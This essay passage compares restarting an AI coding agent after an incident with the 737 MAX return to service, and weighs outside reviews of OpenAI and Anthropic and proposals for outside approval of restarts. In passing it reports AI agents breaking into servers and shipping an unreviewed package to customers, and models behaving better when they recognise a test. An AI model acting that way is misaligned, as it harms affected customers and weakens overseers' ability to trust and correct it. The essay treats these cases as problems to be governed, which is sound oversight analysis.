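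The investigators were not meant to decide whether work could resume, and they could not have cleared a restart because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its planned repairs. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The report appeared on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that some research workloads were running again. OpenAI had seen earlier private versions of the report, which may have influenced its decisions.

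OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew a report of this kind might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing this. But a reviewer who depends on the developer for future invitations is still in a weak position to block a restart.

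Jurkovic and colleagues carried out METR's lighter October review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

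A developer should not use a finding like that to justify returning a tool. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe can still break into somebody's servers, as several did that summer. The finding also becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, and restoring a tool adds to what a model can do.

METR had better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different part of the same risk report and reached a slightly less reassuring conclusion. Using extensive non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings. The review was published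 in November, more than three months after the date it assessed. That delay is acceptable for a report but much too long for a decision about a restart.

### How the 737 MAX returned to service

In aviation, a regulator decides when a grounded plane may fly again. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, but ordered new instructions for pilots. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a second plane crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

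The FAA had a partial diagnosis, relied on a partial remedy and left the system in use, which is uncomfortably similar to OpenAI's July restart. The FAA had complete authority the whole time, so authority alone didn't help.

The 737 MAX took 20 months to return to service. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors instead of relying on one, to act only once each time the plane's nose rose too high, and to push weakly enough for pilots to overcome it. In June 2019, FAA pilots testing the changes in a simulator found a separate problem with the flight computers, and Boeing had to redesign more of the software. Boeing kept predicting return dates that the FAA thought were unrealistically early, and the agency told Boeing this in December 2019.

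FAA pilots flew the redesigned 737 MAX over three days in the summer of 2020. The agency then published its proposed requirements and took public comments for 45 days, while regulators from Canada, Brazil and the EU joined it in evaluating pilot training. It lifted the grounding on 18 November, but each plane still needed new software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a test flight without passengers. Pilots had to complete new training, including time in a simulator. The FAA also approved each newly built plane itself instead of delegating this to Boeing's staff. On 29 December, American Airlines became the first US airline to carry passengers on the plane again.

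Most of these steps have a plausible counterpart for the coding agent:

| Step for the 737 MAX | Counterpart for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Outside experts review the redesign | Somebody outside the team reviews the diagnosis and the repair |
| FAA pilots test the plane themselves | The reviewer runs the replay and writes new held-out tests |
| The public comments on the requirements | People whom the incident affected comment on the restart plan |
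| Pilots complete new training | Approvers and on-call staff practise stopping the agent |
| Every plane passes its own checks | Every installation matches the approved version and passes a short test |

The reviewer's own tests are probably the most valuable of these, since FAA pilots found the computer problem in their 2019 tests.

The 737 MAX is also relevant to OpenAI's argument about learning from use. Ordinary use did reveal a failure that certification had missed, but only after about 17 months in service, when the first crash killed 189 people. During the grounding, however, Boeing and the FAA kept learning from simulators and from flights carrying only crew. A developer can do much the same in an offline environment, though it will miss some things that appear only on the live internet.

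### What does not carry over

The biggest difference is that an aircraft design stays the same. A 737 MAX repaired in 2020 behaved the same way a year later, so 20 months of work allowed many years of flying. A developer that retrains its agent every month would need a new decision every month, so outside approval of each version is unrealistic for routine updates. Outside approval makes more sense for things that change less often, such as the sandbox, the network controls, the procedure for stopping a run and the rules for approving a new version.

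Aviation also has agreed tests, which regulators and manufacturers have developed over decades. They can specify how a plane must handle when it flies too slowly, measure it and mostly agree on the result. For an AI agent, the result can depend on which test is chosen. An official asked to approve Astra on its behaviour in security puzzles could have cited OpenAI's rate of zero or AISI's rate of 12%, and there is no standard for which should count. Investigators could also trace the MAX crashes to a sensor and a piece of software, whereas researchers still disagree about why models go wrong. A model, unlike a plane, may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

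A regulator may also lack independence or competence. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Its 2020 approval for the plane to fly again covered a particular repair, not the manufacturer's work in general. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, a fault unrelated to MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crashes. An outside body that approved AI restarts would need its own engineers and enough computing power to run its own tests, and few institutions have both.

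### Proposals for outside approval

Current proposals mostly give outsiders more information. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how companies train models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic began giving six METR staff such access in October, along with company hardware and a place to work, and that it cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses. OpenAI's arrangement with four outside groups has a similar purpose.

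Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this is a poor substitute for supervision because METR has too few people for the job, some of them have close social ties to staff at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR discloses the ties itself. Gyges wrote before the October arrangement began, and METR can now publish an unwelcome analysis without facing a veto, which answers part of the complaint. It doesn't answer the point about authority, because an embedded evaluator, unlike a bank supervisor, has no legal power to enforce an objection to a restart.

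Others want governments involved. A former OpenAI safety lead called for AI to be regulated like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before releases (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told reporters in August that the field needed tools for coordinating the pace of development across labs and countries (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). In November, California published recommendations that included baseline standards set by the state, and proposals in Congress followed within the week. None was law by 23 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the plans for emergency shutdowns because they don't define what evidence would trigger one. The plans will also need to define, just as clearly,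 what evidence would end a shutdown, because whoever orders one has to know when to lift it.

A more modest rule could take effect sooner. After an incident that harms an outsider or breaches a critical boundary, the developer would show an outside reviewer its diagnosis, repair and restart plan before resuming the affected work. The reviewer could request data, run tests and publish an objection. The developer could proceed despite the objection but would have to explain why. The METR and Redwood investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, so a narrower review might take two or three. Work that can run fully offline could continue during the review.

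This would be excessive for a coding agent that downloaded one unreviewed package on an internal project. But this agent shipped the package to customers, so its developer could at least send them the diagnosis and the restart plan a week before the agent works on the live product again, and let a customer's engineer try to make the agent fail.
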